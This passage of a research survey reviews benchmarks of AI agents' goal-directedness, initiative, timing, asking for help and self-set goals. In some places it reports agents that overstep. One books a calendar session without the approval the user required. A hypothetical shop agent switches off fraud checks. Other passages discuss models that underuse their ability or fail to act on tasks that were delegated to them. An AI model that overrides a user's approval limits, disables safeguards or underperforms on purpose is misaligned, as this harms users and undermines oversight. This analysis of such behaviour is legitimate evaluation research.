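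The reconstructed maps were blurry but showed the agent and the goal in roughly the right places. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many of the model's errors came from a poor picture of the grid rather than from a failure to pursue the goal. Some of the agreement must be chance, since a grid often allows more than one good move. Editing the activations at single layers didn't change the model's moves, so the researchers haven't shown that the model uses these maps to choose its moves.

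In a further experiment, Arghal and colleagues placed a key in the grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door to unlock, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned from games that keys mean progress. The model could walk straight to the goal, but something other than the stated goal sometimes drew it away.

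### What the scores take for granted

The blocks experiment assumes that a model uses more of its ability on small tasks than on large ones. If a model also underuses its ability on the small tasks, the testers will underestimate that ability and overestimate the model's goal-directedness. A model that underused its ability to the same degree on every task could appear perfectly goal-directed. In the tower example, the second model scored 0.60 because its measuring test showed that it could reach 17.0 cm. If it had underperformed in that test too, and appeared able to reach only 16.5 cm, it would have scored 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 0.80.

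Li and colleagues' results support the assumption, since models reasoned longest about questions that they received alone. But a high score is still weaker evidence than a low one. A low score shows that a model failed to do something in a large task that it did in a small one. A model could get a high score either by using its full ability in both tasks or by underusing it equally in both.

The model also has to understand the larger task. If it can measure and stack but doesn't realise that it should measure before stacking, it lacks planning ability, and the formula will wrongly record a lack of goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach. In three of the four tasks, though, the researchers had to add a hint that the first arrangement a model thought of might not be the best.

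It is harder to know whether the model is pursuing the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with taking forty readings of five wooden blocks. Everitt and colleagues compare this to people, who weigh any task against saving their energy. They argue that it is still worth measuring how strongly a model pursues its given goal. That seems right, as long as nobody reads a low score as a general lack of drive. A model may fall short on the towers because it is strongly pursuing brevity. Goals that a model sets for itself could interfere in the same way.

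A higher goal-directedness score isn't always better. A shop agent that used every ability it had to keep orders flowing might switch off the fraud checks. Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical rules require people to forgo some effective means to a good end. *Just Do It!?*, a 2025 work on agents that operate computers, uses the phrase "blind goal-directedness" for a related failing. It uses a language model to judge whether an agent formed undesired intentions and whether it carried them out. These judgments show what the agent was willing to do, but little about how much of its ability it used.

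Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can specify a system's goal precisely enough. If a mouse runs to some cheese, its goal might be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. All three goals fit its behavior, but they would lead to different behavior if a nut replaced the cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that accounting for a system's abilities, as Everitt and colleagues do, could avoid some puzzles about systems that can't reach their goals. But they conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure and shows only how well a formal description fits a system.

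The tower tasks at least have a goal stated in the prompt and a return that defines how to score it. The problem reappears with looser instructions. For example, "keep the order system running" could mean preventing any interruption or preventing lost sales, and an agent might score well on the first and badly on the second.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that any measurement of agency, which it defines as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, depends on a frame of reference. An observer has to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables to treat as causes, what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adapting. Different observers can reasonably make different choices. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and an observer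 needs a further principle to dismiss that goal as trivial.

Such choices can change the score considerably. The mouse with the unreliable nose scored 0.19 when the observer compared its moves with the position of the cheese. The same moves score 0.69, the maximum, when the observer compares them with what the mouse smells, because it follows the scent every time.

The score also depends on whether it covers the model alone or the model with its scaffold. Suppose a developer writes a scaffold that takes twenty readings whenever the model asks for one. The tower-building system now uses nearly all of its measuring ability, though the model is no more thorough than before. Someone who wants tall towers should score the two together, but predicting how the model will behave in a different scaffold calls for scoring the model alone.

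Abel and colleagues make a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to future work. They give a convincing reason for testers to state their choices, but not for treating every choice as equally good, and they suggest themselves that observers might prefer the frames that predict best. People also measure speed relative to something, usually the road, and can check each other's results once they agree on the reference. The blocks experiment fixes most of its frame in advance, including the goal, the random baseline and the abilities that count, so other researchers could repeat it and should get similar scores. They would have less reason to expect the same ranking of models if they chose other subtasks or drew the boundary around a different scaffold.

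## Initiative: acting on needs nobody has stated

An agent can use all its ability to pursue its user's stated goal and still lack initiative, as the shop agent would if it kept every order flowing but ignored the expiring certificate. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do et al., 2026) calls initiative "proactivity" and defines it as anticipatory behaviour meant to address a user's needs, opportunities or problems without an explicit request.

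### Initiative, independence and overstepping

Initiative depends on who thought of the work, not on how much people take part in it, so an agent can show it at any level of independence. Oh and colleagues distinguish three depths of intervention: preparing something without presenting it, suggesting it to the user, and carrying it out without confirmation. In the certificate example, the agent could draft the renewal request, suggest the renewal to the owner, or renew the certificate itself. The owner's involvement differs across the three cases, but the agent shows the same initiative in each because it noticed the same need.

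An agent oversteps when it goes further than its user permits, even if the work is good. In one of Oh and colleagues' scenarios, someone taking a language class tells an agent to ask before adding any review session to the calendar. The agent finds 15 free minutes the next evening, books a session on asking for directions, and then reports what it did. The session is useful and conflicts with nothing, but the agent had no permission to book it and could have shown just as much initiative by proposing it.

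*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) does not count doing the requested task as initiative, however well it is done. It also excludes closing remarks such as "let me know if you need anything", which leave the user to find the need.

### Why restraint has to count

Suppose the shop owner reviews 20 nights. On eight of them, the agent should have dealt with an unstated need, such as an expiring certificate or a nearly full disk. On the other 12, the quiet nights, the agent's instructions covered everything. The table compares three agents. The naive score is the share of the eight needs that the agent acted on. The balanced score is the average of that share and the share of quiet nights on which the agent left things alone.

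| Agent | Needs acted on | Quiet nights left alone | Naive score | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts every night | 8 of 8 | 0 of 12 | 100% | 50% |
| Acts selectively | 6 of 8 | 11 of 12 | 75% | 83% |
| Never acts | 0 of 8 | 12 of 12 | 0% | 50% |

The naive score ranks the selective agent below the one that acts every night, even though the owner would soon stop reading the second agent's messages. Counting the nights each agent handled correctly wouldn't be much better. The agent that never acts would get 60% because quiet nights are more common. The balanced score gives no advantage to an agent that always does the same thing.

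Even the balanced score treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, which they rarely are. A missed certificate could cost the shop a morning's sales, while a needless message takes ten seconds of the owner's time. A needless change to the shop's code might be worse than either. Testers therefore have to weight the errors to suit the work.

*VibeLifeBench* (2026), from Xiaohongshu Dots Studio and Evolvent AI, counts silence as correct when nothing needs doing. Its 200 tasks simulate everyday matters, such as trips, rental disputes and renovations, over a median of 29 days. About a fifth of the 7,453 scripted events change the simulated world without any message to the agent. For example, a flight's status may change to delayed, which the agent will discover only if it checks the booking again. The tasks also contain tempting shortcuts that the agent should refuse. In a task about a trip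 to Japan with the user's parents, the agent has to notice that the mother's passport expires too soon for entry and ignore a fraudulent email demanding a fee to speed up a visa.

The best of seven models, Claude Opus 5, scored 32.5 out of 100. The models did about equally badly on proactivity, where they passed between 16% and 34% of the checks, and on staying within the user's authorisation, where they passed between 18% and 35%. These categories are rough, because the researchers sorted the checks by keywords in their names. Many of the most heavily weighted checks require a lasting record, such as a calendar entry. An agent that noticed a delay but mentioned it only in a chat reply could fail, so some of the missing points reflect a failure to record what the agent had noticed.

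### Unstated needs in conversation

Harfi and colleagues test whether a model notices needs that a user implies in conversation. In one dialogue, a user has finished preparing for an event and mentions that they will load the hatchback after work the next day. One model calls this a clean plan and wishes the user a safe drive. Another suggests packing the car in reverse order of installation, so that the projector stand and extension cord come out first.

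To build such dialogues, a planning model selects which details the simulated user will reveal, with at most one main detail per message. It also writes the criteria for a pass, partial credit or a fail before the tested model replies, so the reply can't influence them. A separate model phrases the user's messages in one of 24 communication styles. The tested model receives only the conversation and isn't told that it is a test of initiative.

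The researchers generated 198 dialogues in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played the assistant. Sixteen models then wrote new replies at the same 624 trigger points, which are the turns that count towards the score, and GPT-5.4 judged the replies. The triggers cover three kinds of unstated need. An emergent need follows from a single detail early in the conversation, and a critical need follows from several details together. Recovery means offering something useful and specific after the user signals that the task is finished, as in the hatchback example.

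| Kind of need | Triggers | Lowest pass rate | Highest pass rate | Mean correlation with six standard benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent | 201 | 20.4% | 72.9% | 0.80 |
| Critical | 232 | 6.5% | 75.4% | 0.86 |
| Recovery | 191 | 1.0% | 37.2% | 0.51 |

The six standard benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction-following. Their scores rise and fall together across the 16 models, with correlations from 0.64 to 0.97. Models that score well on these benchmarks also tend to do well on emergent and critical needs. Recovery fits this pattern less well, and none of its six correlations with the benchmarks remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

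The correlation of 0.51 is above zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.71. Fourteen of the 16 models passed fewer than 20% of the recovery triggers, which leaves little variation for any benchmark to predict. Comparing individual models provides clearer evidence. Kimi K2.6 beats GPT-5.5 on one coding benchmark and comes close on another, but it passed 7.4% of the recovery triggers, against 37.2% for GPT-5.5. Qwen3.5-397B had the highest pass rate on emergent needs but passed only 17.0% of the recovery triggers.

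Of 1,079 failed recovery replies from eight models, 45% repeated work the user already had and 44% were polite, generic goodbyes. A model may have learned that a user who signs off wants a short, warm reply, which is often true.

People did seem to want the extra help. Harfi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the scoring criteria for each recovery trigger and had it reply again. Human raters preferred the new reply to the ordinary one in 80% of 144 non-tied comparisons. The researchers conclude that weak recovery is "a behavioural default, not a capability ceiling", which this report would call a matter of propensity. The experiment only partly supports this conclusion, because the criteria describe what a good reply would address, so the model no longer had to notice the need itself.

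The choice of judge affects the size of the differences between models. GPT-5.5 led on recovery by 25.5 percentage points when GPT-5.4, from the same developer, was the judge. On a subsample of 50 dialogues, it still led, but by 8.2 points with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge and 5.0 with Kimi K2.6. Human raters gave the same verdict as GPT-5.4 on 29 of 45 replies and were within one grade of it on 42.

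ProactBench also covers only half of what the shop owner needs to know, which is whether a model can find something useful to add. It scores only the triggers, the turns at which something was worth adding, so a model that put a specific suggestion into every message would lose nothing for the unwanted ones. Another test is needed to measure whether the model holds back when a suggestion would be unwanted.

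### Need graphs and the trained questioner

*Asking for What Was Never Requested* (Levy, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) scores initiative using a need graph instead of a model as judge. The graph lists every piece of information a task requires and links two needs when an agent must resolve one before it can name the other.

In the paper's example, a customer wants a shop to change the boots in a pending order to size 8, in the same material, but can give only a name and a ZIP code. The agent has to find the customer's account, then the order that contains the boots, then size-8 boots in that material. The account is at depth 0 because the request already points to it, the order is at depth 1, and the new boots are at depth 2. An agent without this initiative asks the customer sixteen times for an email address and order number, and never changes the boots.

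Levy and colleagues call it horizontal proactivity when an agent pursues unstated information that it can already name, and vertical proactivity when it follows up a need that newly found evidence has revealed. They score both from the record of the run. Coverage is the share of the required needs that the agent found. Another measure gives more credit for deeper needs:

depth-weighted recall = Σ w_d C_d / Σ w_d

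where C_d is the share of needs found at depth d, and the weights w_d are 0.5, 1 and 1.5 for depths 0, 1 and 2. If the agent finds the account and the order but not the boots, its coverage is 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. Its depth-weighted recall is (0.5 + 1) ÷ (0.5 + 1 + 1.5), or 50%.

Two further rates measure restraint by recording how often an agent keeps asking while something is missing and how often it stops once it has everything. On development tasks from MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that take several lookups to answer, the language model Qwen3-8B kept asking in 96% of the situations where evidence was missing. But it stopped in only 15% of those where it had all the evidence, so it usually kept asking whether or not it needed more.

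Drawing a graph for every task by hand would be slow, so Levy and colleagues took theirs from three question-answering benchmarks whose creators had already broken the questions into steps. They then used the graphs to train Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters (adjustable weights), to ask better questions.

They divided the agent into a questioner, which asks for one thing at a time or stops, and a drafter, which writes an answer from the evidence. They kept the drafter fixed, so any improvement had to come from the questions. For training, they returned to a point in a recorded run, sampled eight alternative questions and continued the run from each one. The questioner learned to prefer questions whose continuations found the required evidence sooner, and to prefer asking over stopping while evidence was missing.

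The table gives coverage on 200 new tasks per benchmark. Each comparison allows both models the same number of questions, so the trained model's score depends on which model it is compared with.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, prompted only | Qwen3-8B, trained | GPT-OSS-120B, prompted only | Qwen3-8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 78.3% | 89.5% | 77.8% | 84.8% |
| StrategyQA | 78.4% | 85.5% | 80.7% | 85.0% |
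| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.2% | 93.1% | 92.4% | 88.9% |

On MuSiQue, the trained model found about 90% of the needed evidence, against 78% for the same model with only a prompt. It also beat GPT-OSS-120B, a model 15 times larger, on two of the three benchmarks. Its largest lead was on MuSiQue, where the chains of needs are longest. Claude Opus 5, with an ordinary prompt, still scored 2.9 points higher than the trained model on MuSiQue.

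The content of the questions accounts for the gain. When the researchers replaced the trained model's questions with the same number from unrelated tasks, coverage on MuSiQue fell by 34.7 points. Training improved restraint less. On the development tasks, the trained model stopped in only 43% of the situations where it already had everything it needed, up from 15%.

The extra evidence didn't detectably improve the final answers. Each search also covered a pool of only 10 or 20 paragraphs, so an agent could often find deep evidence without first finding the evidence that should lead to it. That weakens the claim to have measured vertical proactivity.

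The training carried over to a different kind of work. Levy and colleagues put the questioner, without further training, into a customer-service agent that dealt with a simulated customer. It raised success on retail tasks from 13% to 34% under one version of the prompt and from 12% to 32% under another, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B reached 17% and 19%. The customer also had to send fewer follow-up messages than with GPT-OSS-120B. However, the test included only 25 retail tasks, and on airline tasks the difference between the two models was too small to be sure of.

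Looking up an order is arguably just a step towards the goal the customer stated, whereas the shop's certificate was a separate need. Need graphs therefore measure a narrow form of initiative, which overlaps with the planning any long task requires. An agent could be excellent at following such chains of steps and still never mention a separate need like the certificate.

People recognise this narrow form fairly reliably but disagree about how to do it well. Two raters judged whether candidate questions addressed a need that the request hadn't stated, and they agreed on 88% of the questions. When they had to choose the better of two questions, they agreed on only 68% of pairs, where guessing would give about 50%. One rater agreed with the training rule on 65% of pairs and the other on 68%. The better question here is the one that led to more of the required evidence, and a user might prefer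 a different one.

### Timing and depth over simulated days

Oh and colleagues built Proactivity-Gym to test whether help arrives at a bad moment or goes further than the user wants, which a need graph can't show. Each of its ten scenarios covers 7 to 10 simulated days, and later events depend on what the agent and the user did earlier.

In one scenario, a user called Jordan asks whether a monitor costs £150. It does, but Jordan's records show that the monitor needs a £10 cable to work with Jordan's laptop, so a good agent explains that the setup costs £160 and arranges to check the stock the next morning. On Sunday the monitor's price falls to £135. If Jordan has already bought it, the agent should prepare a claim for the £15 difference and ask before submitting it; otherwise there is no refund to claim. In other tasks, the opportunity has already lapsed and the agent should do nothing,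 but it gets full credit only if it has checked the relevant records.

Each scenario has three versions of the user, who differ in how much they delegate. One wants to approve both saving a purchase plan and placing the order, another lets the agent save the plan without asking, and a third also lets it spend the £160. Fixed rules that take earlier interactions into account determine whether the simulated user approves a request, and a language model only words the reply.

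Oh and colleagues tested nine models in up to three scaffolds each, for 23 configurations. They scored the quality of the work from 0 to 100. To score timing, they included a point in each scenario where two tasks needed the same limited time or resources. The agent had to take up the urgent task and explicitly postpone the other. They also recorded how often the agent chose the depth of intervention that the user wanted.

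Claude Opus 5 did best, with 65.1 for quality, 51.7% for timing and 52.4% for depth. Every other model averaged below 20% for timing and between 39% and 51% for depth. Across all configurations, agents took up the urgent task 44% of the time but explicitly postponed the other only 11%. Silence didn't count as postponing, so some agents may have prioritized correctly without saying so. Timing also depended on the scaffold. Claude Opus 5 scored 62% in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, and 41% in Claude Code.

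The quality of the work only weakly predicted judgement about when and how far to act. The quality score had a correlation of 0.31 with timing and 0.34 with depth, so it accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in either. The main runs had reasoning switched off. Turning it up to the highest setting for GPT-5.6 Sol raised quality from 50.0 to 58.9 but hardly changed depth.

The agents often did too little. When the user had fully delegated a task, they made no valid attempt to carry it out in 77% of cases, and even Claude Opus 5 made none in 46%. Agents more often matched the wishes of users who liked to review everything than those of users who delegated. An agent that always suggests and never acts would show the same pattern, so this doesn't prove that agents adapt to cautious users.

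### What thirty people would accept

Oh and colleagues also had 30 people read scenarios and imagine themselves as the user. Most were students, and all used language models at least four days a week.

Timing strongly affected whether participants would accept help. They would accept correct help that competed with their current task in 26.7% of cases, and help that the agent prepared overnight in 97.8%, even though the overnight help needed corrections in the morning. The immediate help in these scenarios used computing time or a quota that the current task needed, so the low figure reflects more than a dislike of interruptions. But when the immediate help didn't compete with the current task and took only ten minutes to review, 64.4% of choices still favoured overnight help. One participant who preferred immediate help pointed out that people can't correct an agent midway through its work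 while they are asleep.

Participants rated their trust on a five-point scale over a simulated week. The agent's work was always correct, and only its depth of intervention varied. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent that had respected the user's wishes stopped doing so, and rose by 1.27 when an agent made the opposite change. In one sequence, the agent behaved well, then misjudged the depth, then behaved well again. Trust began at 4.43 and recovered only to 3.43, although participants rated the last action highly appropriate.

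Overstepping bothered participants more than hesitation did. They chose between an agent that made a small mistake but respected the user's wishes about approval and one that made no mistake but ignored those wishes. When the user had required approval, 68.3% of choices favoured the agent that asked but made a mistake. When the user had delegated the task, only 15.0% favoured the agent that made a mistake without asking, and the rest favoured the one that asked unnecessarily but made no mistake. The agents in Proactivity-Gym tended to hesitate rather than overstep, which participants found more forgivable, though one participant stopped trusting an agent that kept seeking approval after the user had told it not to.

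The results differed when language models rated trust in the simulated runs. Their ratings correlated at 0.70 with the quality of the work but only 0.23 with depth. They gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 4.25 out of 5, although it misjudged the depth on nearly half its tasks. A benchmark that uses a model to judge trust could therefore miss much of the overstepping that people mind.

These are reactions to written scenarios, and someone who has lost money to an agent's mistake may weigh accuracy more heavily. The asymmetry still suggests that testers should penalise unauthorised actions more than needless requests.

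### Asking for help

An agent that can't do what its user wants may be able to say what would make it possible. Researchers disagree about whether this is initiative. Oh and colleagues don't count questions that clarify an ambiguous request, while other work treats asking for help as the main case of initiative. It seems right to count a request for help when it points out a need the user hadn't mentioned. Such a request lowers the agent's independence, which is another reason to score initiative and independence separately.

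*ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026), a different benchmark from ProactBench, tested 22 models that take images as input. In a typical case, the user asks what is behind some blocks, and the object is completely hidden. The model can guess, say that it doesn't know, or ask the user to move the blocks. If it asks, it gets a new picture. Other cases involve blurred photographs, unfinished sketches and unhelpful camera angles.

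The models identified 79.8% of the objects when they saw a clear picture, but their accuracy was more than 60 percentage points lower when they had to ask for one. Larger models were not consistently better. InternVL3 with one billion parameters answered 27.1% correctly, compared with 12.7% for the version with eight billion.

Some models that asked for help more often did not understand the problem any better. De Min and colleagues replaced the sensible requests in the multiple-choice list with useless ones, such as rewinding the video when the picture was a sketch. Several models that had rarely asked for help then asked even less. But one version of LLaVA-NeXT chose a request in 49% of cases, up from 37%, apparently because it avoided the option of saying that it didn't know. A count of requests for help would have ranked it among the better models.

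Training helped as long as the reward for asking was low enough. The researchers gave a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer or for giving up, and r points for a valid request. If the model's best guess is right with probability p, guessing scores p points on average, so asking is better whenever p is less than r. With r = 0.5, the model should ask when it is less than 50% sure. With r = 1, asking never scores less than guessing, even when the picture is perfectly clear.

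Qwen2.5-VL-3B behaved much as this predicts. Before training, it answered 11.0% of cases correctly. After training with r = 0.75, its accuracy rose to 38.6%, and it made 1.2 requests per case. With r = 1, it made 15.1 requests per case and rarely reached a correct answer. Another model reached 40.7% accuracy with r = 1 while making 3.7 requests per case, so this setting doesn't always cause such a failure. Both models also improved on kinds of pictures they hadn't been trained on.

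An agent may also need to ask about something that won't matter until later. In *Ask Now, Use Later*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who avoids crowded or loud events but never mentions it. An agent that asks about this while helping with a related task can decline an invitation to a crowded event weeks later, when the user is offline, while an agent that never asked accepts it.

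Their benchmark has 20 simulated users with 284 such preferences between them. Each agent first helps a user with everyday tasks and may ask questions as it works. It then handles new tasks alone, each of which depends on one hidden preference. Eight agents got 15% to 24% of these later tasks right. When the researchers told them the relevant preference, they got 83% to 97% right, and each agent improved by 62 to 77 percentage points. This shows that the agents could act on the preferences but hadn't discovered them.

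Telling the agents that they could ask about lasting preferences changed little, and six of the eight still asked at most once in about seven sessions. When required to ask a question in every session, seven of the eight complied, but only 6% to 10% of their questions uncovered a preference that mattered. On average, they asked each user about 25 questions and uncovered fewer than two of the user's roughly 14 preferences.

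In defining the problem, Wu and colleagues subtract a penalty for asking questions from the expected benefit to future tasks. But their main score counts only later success, and they report the number of questions separately, so an agent could score very well while asking far too many. The low scores are also partly due to the test's design, since the everyday tasks don't reveal which preferences will matter later. A thoughtful human assistant would miss some of them too, and without a human baseline it is hard to tell how much better an agent could reasonably do.

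## Goals a model sets for itself

A self-set goal is one that the agent chooses for itself, and it doesn't have to benefit anybody. This differs from initiative, in which an agent looks for needs that its user has but hasn't mentioned. Self-set goals are hard to test for, because an agent can appear to have one when it has only worked out a step towards someone else's goal, or inferred what that goal is.

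Agents constantly choose subgoals, as the shop agent does when it restarts the queue of waiting orders. It would drop that aim if the orders could go through without the queue. Nearly every agent benchmark indirectly tests the ability to choose subgoals. For example, an agent can't finish METR's longer tasks without dividing them up.

An agent may also have to discover a goal. Suppose the owner gives it an old warehouse program with no manual, only a screen of coloured squares and a counter. The agent presses keys and works out that the counter rises when a box reaches the lorry of the same colour. It had to find out what counted as success, but a programmer had decided that years earlier.

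An agent has a self-set goal in the full sense when it chooses the end itself. For example, a shop owner might leave an agent running on a public holiday after telling it that the shop is closed and nothing needs doing, and the agent might start a history of the town's shops. Researchers have mostly observed such behaviour rather than scored it, because there is no correct goal to compare the agent's choice with.

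### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark that tests whether a model can discover goals. It consists of 135 small games, of which 110 are private so that developers can't train on them. On each turn, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press one of a few keys, click on a cell or undo the last move. The player gets no instructions on what the keys do or how to win, and the designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them finished it.

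The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people:

level score = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the agent took, and h is roughly the median for people who completed the level. The designers cap h / a at 1.15, so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result. An unfinished level scores zero. In a five-level game, the levels have weights from 1 to 5, so the last level counts for a third of the total.

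Suppose people need 10 actions on every level. An agent takes 10 actions on level 1, 20 each on levels 2 and 3, and 40 on level 4, and never finishes level 5. Its level scores are 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.06 and 0, which gives a weighted average of 17%, even though it worked out how to win four of the five levels. A low score can therefore mean either that the agent never understood the game or that it understood it slowly.

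When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did no better that spring. ARC Prize reviewed 160 of their replays and reasoning records in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and found that a common failure was to identify an action's effect correctly but misunderstand how the game worked.

By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on the benchmark in its best run, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Once the best models had learned how a game worked, they generally played it about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

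The scores depend heavily on what information the scaffold preserves. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the "provider adapter" setup, the scaffold also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses older material when a conversation gets long. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results*, the Astra analysis and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

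| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

A scaffold can also include some of what the model is supposed to discover. The foundation hired researchers to build scaffolds around three of the public games, then tried the scaffolds on the rest. With one scaffold, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The official leaderboard excludes such scaffolds because the scores would partly measure the ingenuity of the people who built them.

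ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a model can choose its own goals. The instruction given to every model includes the sentence "Your goal is to win", so the model is given a goal and has to find out what winning consists of. The launch report nevertheless calls goal-setting "a cornerstone of autonomy" and says that the agent must decide what to aim for from "its own intrinsic drive and environmental cues". ARC Prize's September analysis fits the test better, because it defines goal-setting more modestly, as identifying target states "with only sparse rewards", and describes the games' goals as closed-ended.

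The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that its tasks will require new ideas. That would be a harder test of invention, but the agent would still be solving problems it was given rather than choosing its own.

### Agents left without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models as agents without a task, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. After each cycle, the scaffold restarted the agent and gave it its last output as a private note. The agent could store memories and message a human operator, who replied briefly and only when asked. It couldn't run code or act on anything outside.

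The 18 runs fell into three patterns.

In seven runs, including all the GPT-5 and o3 runs, the agent gave itself a project. One o3 agent read about ant colonies and proposed a "negative pheromone" that would steer simulated ants away from bad routes. It worked out the mathematics, wrote a simulation it could not run, and found four bugs by reasoning through the code.

In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. In one, a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator. It began by rereading its notes instead, then revised the experiment so that it predicted only the type of action.

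In the other seven runs, including all three with Opus 4.1, the agent philosophised about its own nature. In one, it started with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank is replaced, and moved on to theories of consciousness and the meaning of finite games.

These agents behaved differently from those in *Agents of Chaos*, which could schedule their own work but rarely or never did so unless asked. Much of the difference may come from the prompt. At the start of each cycle, Szeider's agents read, "You have no external task and can do what you want." A model trained to follow instructions can treat this as an instruction and comply by producing something that looks like free choice. The prompt also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and required it to proactively choose what to explore, so an agent that did nothing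 would have been disobeying.

Some of the goals even repeat the prompt's wording. The o3 agent that studied ants aimed to "build a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration". The many runs about the agent's own nature are also less surprising because the prompt contains little about anything else. It describes the agent as existing in cycles, having a persistent memory and having been started by an operator. The operator had some influence too. The Opus agent took up finitude after the operator remarked that their exchange wasn't an infinite game "since I'm mortal".

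Szeider attributes the patterns to training data and other biases of the models, which seems right, and does not claim that the agents are conscious. All six models received the same prompt, so the differences between them are evidence that the prompt doesn't determine everything. But Szeider ran each model only three times and set its randomness low or to zero where the setting is reported, which makes repeated runs more alike.

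No prompt can be completely neutral, because a language model needs some text to continue. Researchers could still measure how much the prompt contributes by varying it, for example by leaving out the word "explore", describing a garden instead of the agent's memory, or saying that doing nothing is fine. A preference that persisted through all these changes would more clearly be the model's own. Researchers could also interrupt an agent with an ordinary job and see whether it returns to its project afterwards without a reminder. Returning would be better evidence of a self-set goal than working for ten cycles because the scaffold kept starting the agent.

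### Autonomy as dependence on one's own past

An older line of research avoids prompts altogether and looks for autonomy in the statistics of a system's behaviour. Bertschinger and colleagues (2008) started from the idea that an autonomous system determines its own next state and that its environment doesn't determine it. In its simplest form, their measure is

A = H(S′ | E) − H(S′ | S, E)

where S is the system's present state, S′ is its next state and E is the state of the environment. H stands for entropy, the uncertainty that remains about S′ when one knows what comes after the bar. So A is the amount by which knowing the system's own state improves a prediction that already takes the environment into account. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

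For example, suppose a machine is in one of two states each hour, watching or writing. A bell outside rings or stays silent with equal probability. The table compares five rules the machine might follow.

| The machine's rule | Uncertainty, knowing the bell | Uncertainty, knowing the bell and its state | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch if the bell rings, write if not | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose at random | 1 | 1 | 0 |
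| Keep the same activity 90% of the time | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Alternate every hour | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Change activity only when the bell rings | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The measure works well for the first two rules. A machine that only follows the bell gets no credit, and neither does one that behaves randomly, even though nothing outside controls the random one.

The machine that alternates every hour is a clock, and it gets the highest score a two-state system can have. Its current state fully predicts its next one, while the bell provides no information about it. A clock with 60 positions scores higher, at log₂ 60, or 5.9 bits. Russell and Norvig used a clock as their example of a device without autonomy, because its maker had decided its behaviour in advance. The formula can't account for this because it measures whether the causes of the next state lie inside the system, not how they got there.

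It also gives the clock the same score as the machine that changes activity only when the bell rings. That machine seems closer to what people mean by an autonomous agent, because it uses both its own state and the environment.

Seth (2010) developed a related measure that works on recorded data, in *Measuring Autonomy and Emergence via Granger Causality*. One predicts a system's behaviour from the past of its environment alone, then from the environment's past and the system's own, and compares the errors:

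G = ln (error variance without the system's past / error variance with it)

If including the system's own past reduces the error variance from 4 to 1, G is ln 4, or 1.39. When the data follow a normal distribution, this equals one bit on the other measure. The clock's G is infinite because its past predicts it without error.

A system still seems to need its behavior to depend on its own past if it is to pursue its own goal over time. A machine that only responds to a bell couldn't do this, because nothing it did in one hour would affect what it did in the next. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, as long as the observer has chosen the environment sensibly. A clock's score, for example, drops to zero if the observer counts a second, synchronized clock as part of the environment.

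For a language-model agent, the state would be the text that the scaffold carries from one step to the next. A base model that is fed its own output could then score very high while writing endless imaginary log entries. A few runs would not be enough to estimate the probabilities of whole texts, so a tester would have to reduce each step to something like its topic. An agent that returned to writing a history of a town's shops after every interruption would score well, but so would an agent whose developer had scheduled that topic. The tester would therefore also need evidence about where the topic came from.

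### Whether a goal needs a lasting owner

In *Position*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue that language-model agents struggle to meet even the four preconditions for being agents. An observer must be able to tell the agent apart from its surroundings (identifiability). It must remain the same agent during a session (continuity) and from one session to the next (persistence). Its descriptions and actions must not contradict each other (consistency).

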